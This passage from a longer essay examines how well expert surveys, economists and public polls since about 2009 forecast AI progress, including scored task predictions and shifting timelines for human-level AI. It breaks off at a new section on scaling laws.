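At a 2016 conference in Toronto, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *Fortune* that he thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers that Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, two other leading researchers, shared the stage and did not object.

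The longer deadline passed in 2026. The average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects radiology employment to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all jobs.

Gans separates the prediction from the advice. The advice was bad, since a hospital that followed it would now be short of doctors. Salaries are a poor test of the prediction, because software could read scans better than people and still leave radiologists with plenty to do. AI has changed the work. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) describes a Mayo Clinic radiologist who helped develop a tool that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image. Hinton was wrong by the standard he set in 2016, which included a deadline. He later admitted that he had focused too narrowly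 on image analysis and misjudged the speed, but The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that he still thinks the direction was right.

Yet Hinton had long thought that machines smarter than people were decades away, so he did not simply expect everything too soon. He understood the method as well as anyone, but he could not predict from it which jobs machines would learn first.

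The false alarms and the boom grew out of the same belief, that large networks improve quickly when they have enough examples. One likely reason the outcomes differed is that some mistakes do more harm than others. People will tolerate a chatbot that gets the Monty Hall problem wrong, but not a car that misjudges a pedestrian. Sutskever and his colleagues set no date in 2011 for better machine-written text, and the famous dates were for cars and radiologists. Someone who judged deep learning by those promises in 2019, a year before GPT-3, would have had good reason to doubt the next one.

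## Surveys of AI experts and how their forecasts scored

Surveys can collect forecasts from the many researchers who never publish a date for human-level AI, because everyone is sent the same questions. But the surveys closest to 2010 were small and mostly polled conference audiences. They included questions about human-level AI and hardly any about writing, drawing or programming. In 2016, several hundred machine-learning researchers answered questions about such tasks, and enough time has passed to score some of their answers.

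### Conference polls around 2010

In March 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a Washington conference for people working on general AI. They asked, among other things, when a machine would pass the Turing test by convincing people in conversation that it was human. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports the median answers as 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%.

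Whether any machine has passed the Turing test yet depends on how long the conversation lasts. In 2025, 15 years before the median date, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The judges took the model for the human 73% of the time. But when people at AGI-09 asked which version of the test to consider, the interviewers specified one lasting an hour, since a chatbot might use tricks to pass a five-minute test.

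The respondents were worse at predicting which method would work. Their options included neural networks, probability theory, evolutionary learning and a large hand-coded store of knowledge. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that no technique had more than a few supporters, though probability theory had the most, and that respondents strongly agreed on combining many approaches. Most also doubted that $100 billion a year would speed up the work by much. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports that they were especially sceptical about spending it on only a few approaches. They were probably sincere, since they stood to gain from more funding. The boom came from companies that spent enormous sums on one approach.

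One respondent did anticipate part of it. This person thought advances in language processing might let a machine pass a third-grade school exam without being as intelligent as a third grader.

People who attend a conference on general AI usually already think it is worth attempting, so they are likely to forecast early dates. The people polled in 2006 at AI@50, a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, were handpicked academics who mostly worked on other topics. Asked when computers would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% said it would take more than 50 years and another 41% said never. Simulating every aspect of human intelligence is harder than holding a conversation, so the choice of respondents explains only part of the difference in forecasts.

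In January 2011 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute polled participants at their own conference on machine intelligence. Sandberg reported the median forecasts in *When will we get our robot overlords?* (2011): a 10% chance of human-level machines by 2028, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2150. He called the poll a small study of a self-selected group that proved nothing in particular. Participants also estimated the chance that IBM's Watson program would beat two human champions in a television quiz. Their median estimate was 64.5%, and Watson won the next month.

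Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller tried to survey a wider sample in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to people from two conferences, one on the philosophy of AI and one on general AI, to the members of the Greek AI association, and to the 100 most-cited authors in the field. About 170 people replied, including 29 of the 100 most-cited authors.

| Survey | Who answered | What the machine must do | 10% | 50% | 90% |
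|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 people at a conference on general AI | Pass a Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Oxford, 2011 | Participants at a conference on machine intelligence | Reach human level | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | About 170 people in four groups | Do most human professions at least as well as a typical person | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The most-cited authors gave 2050 as their median year for an even chance, ten years later than the whole sample. Their answers are the closest in the table to a mainstream AI view, but 71 of the 100 didn't respond, and researchers who think the question is silly are likely to ignore the survey.

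The middle dates agree quite well, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same small community attended several of these conferences and Sandberg suspected that people who answer such surveys share a similar mental model. When Müller and Bostrom asked which research would contribute most to human-level AI, cognitive science came first, ahead of neural networks and large datasets.

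### Thirty-two tasks

For a 2016 survey, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and four colleagues wrote to everyone with a paper at either of the two main machine-learning conferences of 2015. About a fifth replied, 352 people in all. These researchers worked on the technology that was about to take off, and most had no special interest in general AI.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." The surveyed researchers also forecast when 32 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, would become feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to.

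The survey showed each person four of the 32 tasks at random and split people evenly between two answer formats. With 352 people, that comes to about 22 answers per task in each format. A median from so few people can easily move by some years if a handful of others reply.

The researchers also judged what had driven progress. The price of computing had fallen by a factor of 20 in the previous decade, and Grace and her colleagues asked how much less progress there would have been if it had fallen only by a factor of five. The median answer was 50% less. The median was also 50% if there had been half as much progress in algorithms, and 40% if half as much effort had gone into training data. So the researchers surveyed in 2016 considered hardware and data important, yet their forecasts for machine writing were still mostly too cautious.

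### Asking for a year or a probability

Half the researchers had to name the years by which a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The others had to give its probability within 10, 20 and 50 years. Anyone with consistent beliefs should give the same forecast either way, but the two groups often differed widely. Some of the median answers were:

| Task | Years until an even chance | Probability within 10 years |
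|---|---|---|
| Write a history essay that earns high grades at school | 7 | 25% |
| Write readable Python code for a simple algorithm | 10 | 50% |
| Compose and record a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 10 | 27.5% |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 30 | 1% |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 35 | 5% |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 5.5 | 55% |
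| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players half the time, using video of the screen | 5 | 70% |
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 4 | 90% |

People who named years gave AI an even chance of writing a good school essay by 2023, while people who gave probabilities didn't reach 50% until 2036. Across all 32 tasks, the ten-year probabilities add up to about 13 tasks feasible by 2026. Interpolating linearly between the dates from the group that named years gives 18 or 19 by then.

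Forecasts for HLMI show the same effect. The median researcher put an even chance of HLMI 40 years away when asked for a year, but gave it a 30% chance in 40 years when asked for a probability. But in a sample of ten tasks, Patrick Levermore, who later scored the survey, found that asking for a probability gave later forecasts for only five, the same forecasts for three and earlier ones for two.

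Changing the subject of the question mattered even more. Some researchers were asked about particular occupations and then about the automation of all occupations. Their median forecast for a 50% chance of full automation was 90 years, compared with 40 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 0.01% for full automation and 10% for HLMI. Machines that can do every task can also do every job, so full automation cannot come later than HLMI. The researchers also expected their own job to last 50 years, ten years longer than the HLMI forecast implied.

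Thinking about surgeons and truck drivers may remind people of obstacles they overlook when asked about "every task". It is also possible that no respondent had a settled belief about a date decades ahead, and that they formed one only when asked. Either way, the answers are hard to use, because a forecaster who quotes "what AI researchers think" can pick a date 50 years later by quoting the question about occupations instead.

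Individual researchers also disagreed widely about when HLMI would arrive, but they mostly didn't know it. More than half guessed that their views differed "not much" from the typical AI researcher's. Forecasts also differed by where researchers had studied, with a combined forecast of 30 years for those who had studied in Asia and 74 years for those who had studied in North America.

### Levermore's marks

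In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) checked which of the 32 tasks had been done by February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. A task counted as feasible if a laboratory could finish it within a year, so he subtracted that year and compared the results with the five-and-a-half-year forecasts of the group that named years. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine tasks to be done by then, and he judged that ten were.

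There are two versions of his post. One gives a Brier score of 0.19, while the other, in which Levermore prints a verdict for every task, gives 0.21. The verdicts make it possible to check the second figure. He rounded each forecast down to the nearest stated probability, and up to 10% if it was lower than that. This puts 24 tasks at 10%, of which six happened, seven at 50%, of which three happened, and one at 90%, which happened:

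$$\frac{18(0.1)^2 + 6(0.9)^2 + 7(0.5)^2 + 1(0.1)^2}{32} = \frac{6.80}{32} \approx 0.21$$

Changing the verdict on one of the six surprises would lower the score to 0.19. Levermore admits his verdicts are somewhat subjective, and his 90% range for the number of tasks done is 7 to 15.

Levermore also calculated that if the researchers had multiplied or divided all their expected waits by 1.5, they would have scored between 0.26 and 0.29, depending on the direction and the version. That is decent evidence that they got the overall pace about right. It is little evidence that their HLMI forecasts are accurate, since, as he points out, people who forecast well over six years may not do so over forty.

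But the experts' views on which tasks would come first barely improved their score. Someone who expected the same total of nine tasks, but had no idea which nine, could have given every task a 28% chance and scored about 0.22.

Levermore judged the forecasts more favorably. He shuffled them among the tasks at random, got a worse score of 0.31, and took the difference as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would move fastest. But he reported only one shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. A shuffled forecast is also easy to beat, because it attaches the researchers' confident probabilities to the wrong tasks. The researchers did know that poker would come before publishable theorems, but they didn't know enough of this kind to do much better than an uninformed forecast.

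### Text early, laundry late

The researchers misjudged the order in which AI would achieve the tasks. They had given eight tasks at least an even chance of being achieved by the time Levermore checked, but AI had not yet achieved four of them: beating the best StarCraft 2 players, beating the best Angry Birds players, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and folding laundry.

The six tasks that came sooner than expected were mostly about language. Levermore judged that machines could transcribe speech, write Python code, answer open-ended questions, give good answers to questions with no settled answer, explain their moves in a game, and make realistic video of a scene from new angles. Levermore concluded that AI had moved faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

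The result for games needs a qualification, because the researchers forecast what laboratories could do, while Levermore mostly had to score what laboratories had done. Hardly any large laboratory was trying to master Angry Birds, for example. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professional StarCraft 2 players ten games to nil in matches announced in January 2019, but it took its information directly from the game instead of from video of the screen. Perhaps a version that used video would have followed if DeepMind had thought it worth the money. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual Atari test, but Levermore marked the Atari task as not done because the survey said "all Atari games".

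The missed forecast for laundry folding is harder to excuse, because companies were trying to build folding machines and had a financial incentive to succeed. Japan's Seven Dreamers went bankrupt in 2019 with its machine unfinished, and FoldiMate, which was also developing one, had closed by 2021.

### Three forecasts that fell due in 2026

The ten-year forecast period ended in mid-2026, and the writing, coding and music tasks in the table are a useful check on the forecasts' accuracy.

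The essay had to earn high grades in a school history class and get past plagiarism detectors. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the main paper on the survey, combined both groups' answers and gave an even chance that AI could do this by 2026. Levermore marked the task as not done in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT opened, which seems strict. The next month OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had earned the top grade, a 5, on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which includes essays. In 2016 plagiarism detectors looked for copied passages, and newly generated text contains few, so by that standard AI could write the essay about three years earlier than forecast. Detectors now also look for machine-written prose, so a teacher today might read the condition differently.

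For the coding task, a system had to write concise, readable Python for a simple algorithm such as quicksort, a standard sorting method. Both groups gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2026. OpenAI's Codex, a language model trained on public code, could write quicksort in 2021. A strict judge could object that the survey let the system see only a description of a sorted list and some examples of quicksort sorting lists, while Codex had certainly seen many finished quicksort programs in training. Levermore counted the task as done, and later models can write so much more than quicksort that the objection now matters only for scoring the forecast.

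The song forecast is the hardest to score. A system had to produce a complete recording good enough for the US Top 40, and the two groups gave this a 50% and a 27.5% chance of happening by 2026. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", by an AI-generated act called Breaking Rust, topped *Billboard*'s chart of country downloads. A song can top that chart with only a few thousand sales, while the Top 40 requires a far larger audience. But the question was whether a song is good enough, and many good songs never chart. Marketing and listeners' feelings about machines also affect a song's position. The forecast is best left unresolved, and the difficulty of scoring it shows how badly the task suited forecasting.

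The researchers' worst error was in mathematics. They gave AI an even chance of matching the best Putnam entrants by 2051, which was 35 years away. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek said that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 competition, where the best human score was 90. DeepSeek marked the answers itself, and the model had far more computing power available than a student does, but the forecast would still be far off even if the marking was somewhat generous.

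Respondents expected machines to take even longer, 50 years, to prove publishable theorems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which Levent Alpöge worked on with Claude, makes that date of 2066 look very late. It does not settle the forecast, because the survey required machines to find and prove theorems routinely on their own.

### Writers safe, dishwashers doomed

Other experts made the same mistake about the order. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated how easily computers could take over 702 American occupations. Their best-known conclusion was that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two.

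Machine-learning researchers first helped them label 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then described all 702 occupations by nine features and trained a statistical model on the labels to estimate the probability that each occupation was automatable. The features represented three abilities they thought would be hard to automate: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. Two of the features, originality and knowledge of the fine arts, represented creative intelligence.

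Frey and Osborne knew that programs could already compose music and draw. They argued that the difficulty was stating what makes a work good clearly enough to program it, and that people disagree about this. The argument was sensible as long as somebody had to write the standard down, but a generative model learns it from millions of examples, without anyone having to agree on a definition. Frey and Osborne expected machines that learn from data to automate much non-routine work, but they didn't extend the idea to taste.

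Their model gave writers and authors a 3.8% chance of automation and fine artists 4.2%, compared with 77% for dishwashers, 90% for roofers and 96% for restaurant cooks. These estimates have no dates, so nobody can give them a Brier score, and the low figure for writers could still prove right if readers insist on human authors. But the model's ranking was close to the reverse of the order in which automation reached these jobs.

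Later studies measured exposure, meaning how much of a job AI could affect. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, counted a task as exposed if a language model could halve the time it took without loss of quality. They estimated that about 80% of American workers had jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and that 19% had jobs in which at least half were. Translators, poets and creative writers were among the most exposed, while dishwashers and short-order cooks had no exposed tasks.

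The two studies conflict less than this suggests. Eloundou and her colleagues asked only about language models and the software built on them, which couldn't do physical work such as washing dishes. A writer who works twice as fast also still has a job, at least if people want more writing. Some jobs looked vulnerable in both kinds of study. Frey and Osborne gave telemarketers a 99% chance of automation, and telemarketers also came first in a 2023 ranking of exposure to language models by Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans.

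Experts seem to have ranked tasks by how hard people find them to learn or how much people admire them. They would have done better to consider how many recorded examples of people doing each task AI could learn from, a factor that Moravec's forecast for household robots also left out.

### The date for human-level AI since 2016

Some researchers had started to revise their forecasts for machine writing before ChatGPT was released. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 296 machine-learning researchers, mostly in the autumn of 2019, several months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. The forecast year by which a machine would have an even chance of writing a bestselling book had moved from 2059 to 2034. Zhang and colleagues suggest that new transformer-based language models may explain the change.

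Yet the date for human-level AI hardly moved. It was 2060, compared with 2058 when they analysed the 2016 answers in the same way, even though their new definition was easier and required only 90% of economically relevant tasks. Among 49 people whom they matched to their 2016 answers, the date moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people the change could be chance. The surveyed researchers thus brought one task forward by 25 years without bringing the general date forward, which suggests they saw little connection between language and human-level AI. The format of the question again affected the answers, as people who named years gave waits 57% shorter than people who gave probabilities.

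AI Impacts has repeated its survey three times with nearly the same questions. Its researchers combine the answers by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaging the curves from both formats. The 2016 survey's date is therefore usually given as 2061, although the median answer among people who named a year was 40 years, or 2056.

| Survey taken in | Researchers | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance that all occupations are automatable |
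|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for HLMI moved by a year or two, while researchers built GPT-2, GPT-3 and the first good image generators. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT came out between those surveys, in what AI Impacts calls "an eventful fourteen months". The survey can't show that ChatGPT caused the change, especially as the 2023 sample covered six publication venues and the 2022 sample only two. But the timing suggests that many specialists changed their minds when the public did, in response to a product built with methods they had been able to read about for years.

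The jobs date at first went the other way, moving later between 2016 and 2022, but it then moved 48 years earlier. It was still 56 years from the HLMI date in 2024, so the contradiction in the original survey has persisted. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* deals with this by pooling the answers on tasks and jobs. It recommends quoting a range instead of the median, with a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range describes the researchers' answers more fairly, but a span of 55 years is of little use to a forecaster.

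AI Impacts collected the answers for the latest of these surveys, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. About one in ten of the people invited replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results. The leading AI companies are also likely to be under-represented, because they now publish less in the venues from which the survey draws its names. A list of conference authors covered most of the leading researchers in 2016, but it now leaves out many of the people who train the largest models, and they may well expect faster progress.

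Other samples give very different dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median date of 2050 for AGI, under a demanding definition and assuming it arrives before 2100. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers online. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of them thought AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Cybernews's definition required only the level of a well-trained person across many intellectual tasks, and 103 volunteers are a weak sample. Even so, the two groups' median answers are about 20 years apart.

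Some forecasts of nearer, more definite events can already be scored. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had again expected slower progress than occurred. Experts can also disagree widely about such events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven, so AI may already have solved one, 14 years before the deadline, if the Clay Institute accepts the proof and the scorers credit Claude rather than Alpöge.

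## What the public expected, compared with experts

People at AGI-09 considered when a computer would pass for human in conversation. A year later, the American public answered much the same question, and a large majority said it would happen.

### Two telephone polls

In April 2010 the Pew Research Center, which runs opinion polls, and *Smithsonian* magazine had interviewers telephone 1,546 American adults and read out a list of things that might happen by 2050. One item was "computers that can carry on a conversation just like a human being". According to Pew Research Center's *Life in 2050* (2010), 81% thought this would definitely or probably happen. The interviewers put each item below to about half the sample, so each answer has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. The list included ten items on science and technology:

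| By 2050 | Definitely | Probably | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers converse like people | 28% | 53% | 81% |
| There is a cure for cancer | 18% | 53% | 71% |
| Artificial limbs work better than natural ones | 20% | 46% | 66% |
| Astronauts land on Mars | 14% | 49% | 63% |
| Ordinary people travel in space | 14% | 39% | 53% |
| Cloning brings back an extinct animal | 9% | 42% | 51% |
| We find evidence of life elsewhere | 12% | 38% | 50% |
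| We clone human beings | 12% | 36% | 48% |
| Most Americans carry identity chips in their bodies | 9% | 39% | 48% |
| Brain scans show what people are thinking | 7% | 35% | 42% |

The interviewers recorded "don't know" only if people volunteered it, and just 1% did so on the question about talking computers. Pew's Eileen Yam told the 80,000 Hours podcast that when Pew offers "not sure" as an answer, up to about a fifth of people choose it on some AI questions, even though 95% have now heard at least a little about AI. Some of the 81% probably had no opinion before they were asked.

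Pew and *Smithsonian* polled another 1,001 adults in February 2014 about the next 50 years. Pew Research Center's *U.S. Views of Technology and the Future* (2014) reports that 51% expected computers to become as effective as people at creating important works of art, such as music, novels, films or paintings, while 45% did not. Among college graduates, 59% did not expect it. The poll reached 347 graduates, so the margin of error for that group is about six points, and most graduates nationally probably doubted it.

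Whether the 51% have been proved right depends on the word "important" in the question they heard on the telephone. Pew's own summary described the item as art "indistinguishable from that produced by humans", which is an easier standard. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh found in 2024 that ordinary readers could not reliably tell ChatGPT's poems from those of famous poets. The forecast has therefore come true by the summary's wording, at least for short poems, but critics could still disagree about whether computers have made important art when the forecast period ends in 2064.

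### Did the public know something?

General optimism about technology may explain why most Americans said yes to most items on the list, but it doesn't explain why they put talking computers first, at 81%. The other nine items allow a rough comparison. On average, 55% of people expected each of them, 26 points fewer than expected talking computers. The cancer cure was ten points behind talking computers, more than the sampling error of about six points on that difference.

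Fiction doesn't explain the public's expectations of computers well either. Films had shown talking computers for decades, but usually aboard spaceships, and only 53% expected ordinary people to travel in space. In 2014, 39% expected teleportation and 33% expected colonies on other planets. People probably also drew on what they had seen for themselves. Computers had improved enormously within their lifetimes, and automated telephone systems could already talk, though badly. Meanwhile, nobody had walked on the Moon since 1972, and NASA was about to retire the space shuttle. People could sensibly expect more from computers than from rockets without knowing anything about neural networks.

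By late 2026 conversation was arguably the only one of the ten that had clearly happened. The public ranked it first, which a random ranking would have done one time in ten, so this is some evidence, though not much, that the public knew something. Brain scans came last, but in 2023 researchers at the University of Texas at Austin used a language model to turn scans of people listening to stories into the rough gist of those stories. The public had ranked two uses of the same technology first and last, which suggests that people had no particular method in mind.

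The graduates' doubts about art seem to have been more specific than a general caution about the future. In 2010 graduates were less likely than others to expect a landing on Mars or mind-reading by brain scan, but in 2014, 85% of people who had attended college expected laboratories to grow organs for transplant, compared with 81% of all adults. The graduates' doubts about art also matched those of Frey and Osborne, who had just given writers and artists a very low chance of automation.

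The public's answers make a poor forecast, even if its ranking was good, because the percentage of people who expect something is not the probability that it will happen. All of the 81% could have thought the chance was only 60%. If "definitely" means a 95% chance, "probably" 70%, "probably not" 30% and "definitely not" 5%, the public's average estimate for conversing computers by 2050 is about 69%, compared with 63% for the cancer cure and 53% for space travel.

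The poll also gave no hint of when in the 40 years the event would come. Somebody who expected talking computers in 2049 gave the same answer as somebody who expected them in 2012. If we spread the 69% evenly, with the same chance in every year that it hasn't happened yet, the probability of success within the 12.6 years before ChatGPT's release is

$$1 - (1 - 0.69)^{12.6/40} \approx 0.31$$

A forecaster who gave a probability of 31% would have received a Brier penalty of 0.48, nearly twice the penalty for a forecast of 50%. The assumptions are crude, but any reasonable set would leave the same difficulty. The public was right about the direction, but an investor or a government could not have planned around its forecast.

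Experts and the public may not disagree over such long periods. Researchers who named years in the 2016 survey gave AI a 50% chance of writing a bestseller within 30 years, well before the 2064 deadline in Pew's question about art. Finding a difference between the groups required asking both for dates.

### Human-level machines: 2061 or 2039?

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, did so in early 2017. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, surveyed 200 authors from AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of The Conversation, a website that publishes articles by academics. He borrowed Müller and Bostrom's question about when machines would match a typical person in most professions. These were the median answers:

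| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Readers | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

Walsh gave every group the same definition in the same few weeks, so neither the wording nor the date can explain the gap of more than 20 years. The choice of readers might explain it, because they found the survey through an article about a program that had just beaten top poker players and about how many jobs machines could take over. They were hardly typical of the people Pew had telephoned, since 85% of the site's readers had a degree. The experts' last two dates are also unreliable, because the survey listed no specific years beyond 2100, only "after 2100" and "never".

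The readers' forecast of 2039 was almost the same as the 2040 that Müller and Bostrom had obtained from their respondents with this definition. More than 40% of those respondents came from groups that worked on general AI. Walsh's AI experts therefore differed from his readers about as much as they differed from Müller and Bostrom's experts.

Walsh also asked which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation in the next two decades. The robotics experts chose 29 on average, the AI experts 31 and the readers 36.5. He concluded that public expectations might need to be "dampened", partly because earlier disappointments had led to the field losing its funding. He listed manipulation, common-sense reasoning and understanding natural language among the areas where AI still struggled. He was right to worry about manipulation, but AI soon became much better at language after the transformer was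 introduced in June 2017, the same month his paper came out.

The general public gave even earlier dates than Walsh's readers. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) surveyed 2,000 adults in 2018 for *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on American attitudes, and asked for the probability that machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median answers were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068 (Center for the Governance of AI, *High-level machine intelligence*). When Zhang and Dafoe combined the answers using the method from the 2016 expert survey, they got an even chance by 2026, 35 years before the experts' date of 2061.

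That comparison is not quite fair, because the 2016 experts were forecasting machines that beat human workers at every task. Zhang and Dafoe thought the gap was too large for differing definitions to explain, and said a 2017 pilot using the 2016 survey's definition had given similar results. But the pilot question they print covers only systems with "the intelligence of an average human being", a much lower standard, so the pilot doesn't rule out definitions as the explanation.

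*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) offers a better comparison. It surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018, asking when there would be an even chance of a single system that could do 90% of the tasks people are paid for at least as well as a typical human. The median answer from the 164 who finished the survey was 32.5 years, or about 2051. In late 2019, Zhang and colleagues also used a 90% standard and got 2060 from machine-learning researchers. With similar definitions and surveys from nearly the same years, the public still expected such AI at least two decades sooner than the experts did.

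Calling this foresight would be generous. At the end of 2026, machines still fell short of doing almost all economically relevant work, which includes roofing and cooking, though a forecast of even odds allows for that. The middle half of the answers for 2028 ran from 30% to 70%, and people often say something near 50% when they have no idea. The 195 respondents with degrees in computing or engineering gave medians of 50% for 2028 and 70% for 2038, hardly different from everyone else's. The date in AI Impacts' surveys has since moved to 2042, close to the one Walsh's readers gave. The readers may turn out to have been right, but a change in another group's forecast can't settle that.

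### The public becomes the cautious group

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly asks experts and the public the same questions about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds, with 339 experts. The public group consists largely of keen participants in earlier research, weighted to resemble the US population. On most questions, this group expected slower progress than the experts. The median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10%. Experts gave AI a 32% chance of being at least as important as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution, and the public gave it 22%.

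The groups still overlapped a good deal. When one expert and one member of the public were paired at random, the expert predicted faster progress only 16% more often than chance. Murphy and his colleagues also checked whether careless answers explained the difference. They grouped members of the public by their accuracy in other studies and found that neither the better nor the worse forecasters systematically expected more progress.

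One of these forecasts concerned FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on its first three tiers by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Both forecasts were almost certainly too low, and the public's was further off. In September 2026 Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared even the harder fourth tier saturated after GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of it.

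METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the longest software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, rating each task by how long it takes a human expert. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a survey that asked what the record would be at the end of 2026 and when it would reach eight hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The last column below shows how long each doubling after 2026 would have to take for the record to reach eight hours in the middle of the forecast year.

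| Group | Record at end of 2026 | Eight hours reached | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 2.8 years |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 1.3 years |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 7.4 years |

Superforecasters are generalists who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The public expected the record to double in about eight months, and then to take more than seven years to double again. These are medians from two separate questions, so perhaps few people held both views. Still, all three groups expected a marked slowdown, and the public expected progress to almost stop. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year.

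The public's view also changed least. The institute asked the same people twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040. They answered on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where 7 means the technology of a decade and 8 the technology of a century. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25.

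The public was also more cautious than experts about what rapid AI progress would achieve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, a survey from June and July 2026, the median expert predicted 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. The public expected fewer deaths with rapid progress too, but the difference between the two scenarios was smaller.

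One possible reason for the reversal is that people who dislike AI play down its progress. Only 42% of the public in the spring survey expected AI to have a good effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts. But Zhang and Dafoe's respondents thought human-level machines would come soon, even though more of them expected such machines to do harm (34%) than good (just over a quarter).

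The survey questions have changed more than the public's mood. Walsh asked about machines that match people at nearly everything, as did Zhang and Dafoe, while the institute found the clearest differences between the public and experts on test scores, working hours and software tasks, often after supplying the current figure. When pollsters ask about major milestones, the public can still predict much faster progress than experts do. The AIMS survey, which *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) describes as nationally representative, asked American adults in 2023 to guess how many years away several kinds of AI were. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports medians of two years for AGI and five for both human-level AI and superintelligence. Some researchers expect superintelligence to follow human-level AI very quickly, but hardly any would put AGI three years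 before human-level AI, since most use the two terms for roughly the same thing.

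## Scaling laws and which parts of the jump could be calculated

A forecaster who trusts neither the experts nor the public can extend a measured trend instead. Moravec and Legg did this with the speed of computers, but speed is only an input. A more useful curve would show how much programs improve at language when trained with more text or computation. By 2010, researchers had published several curves of this kind.

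### Curves on record by 2010

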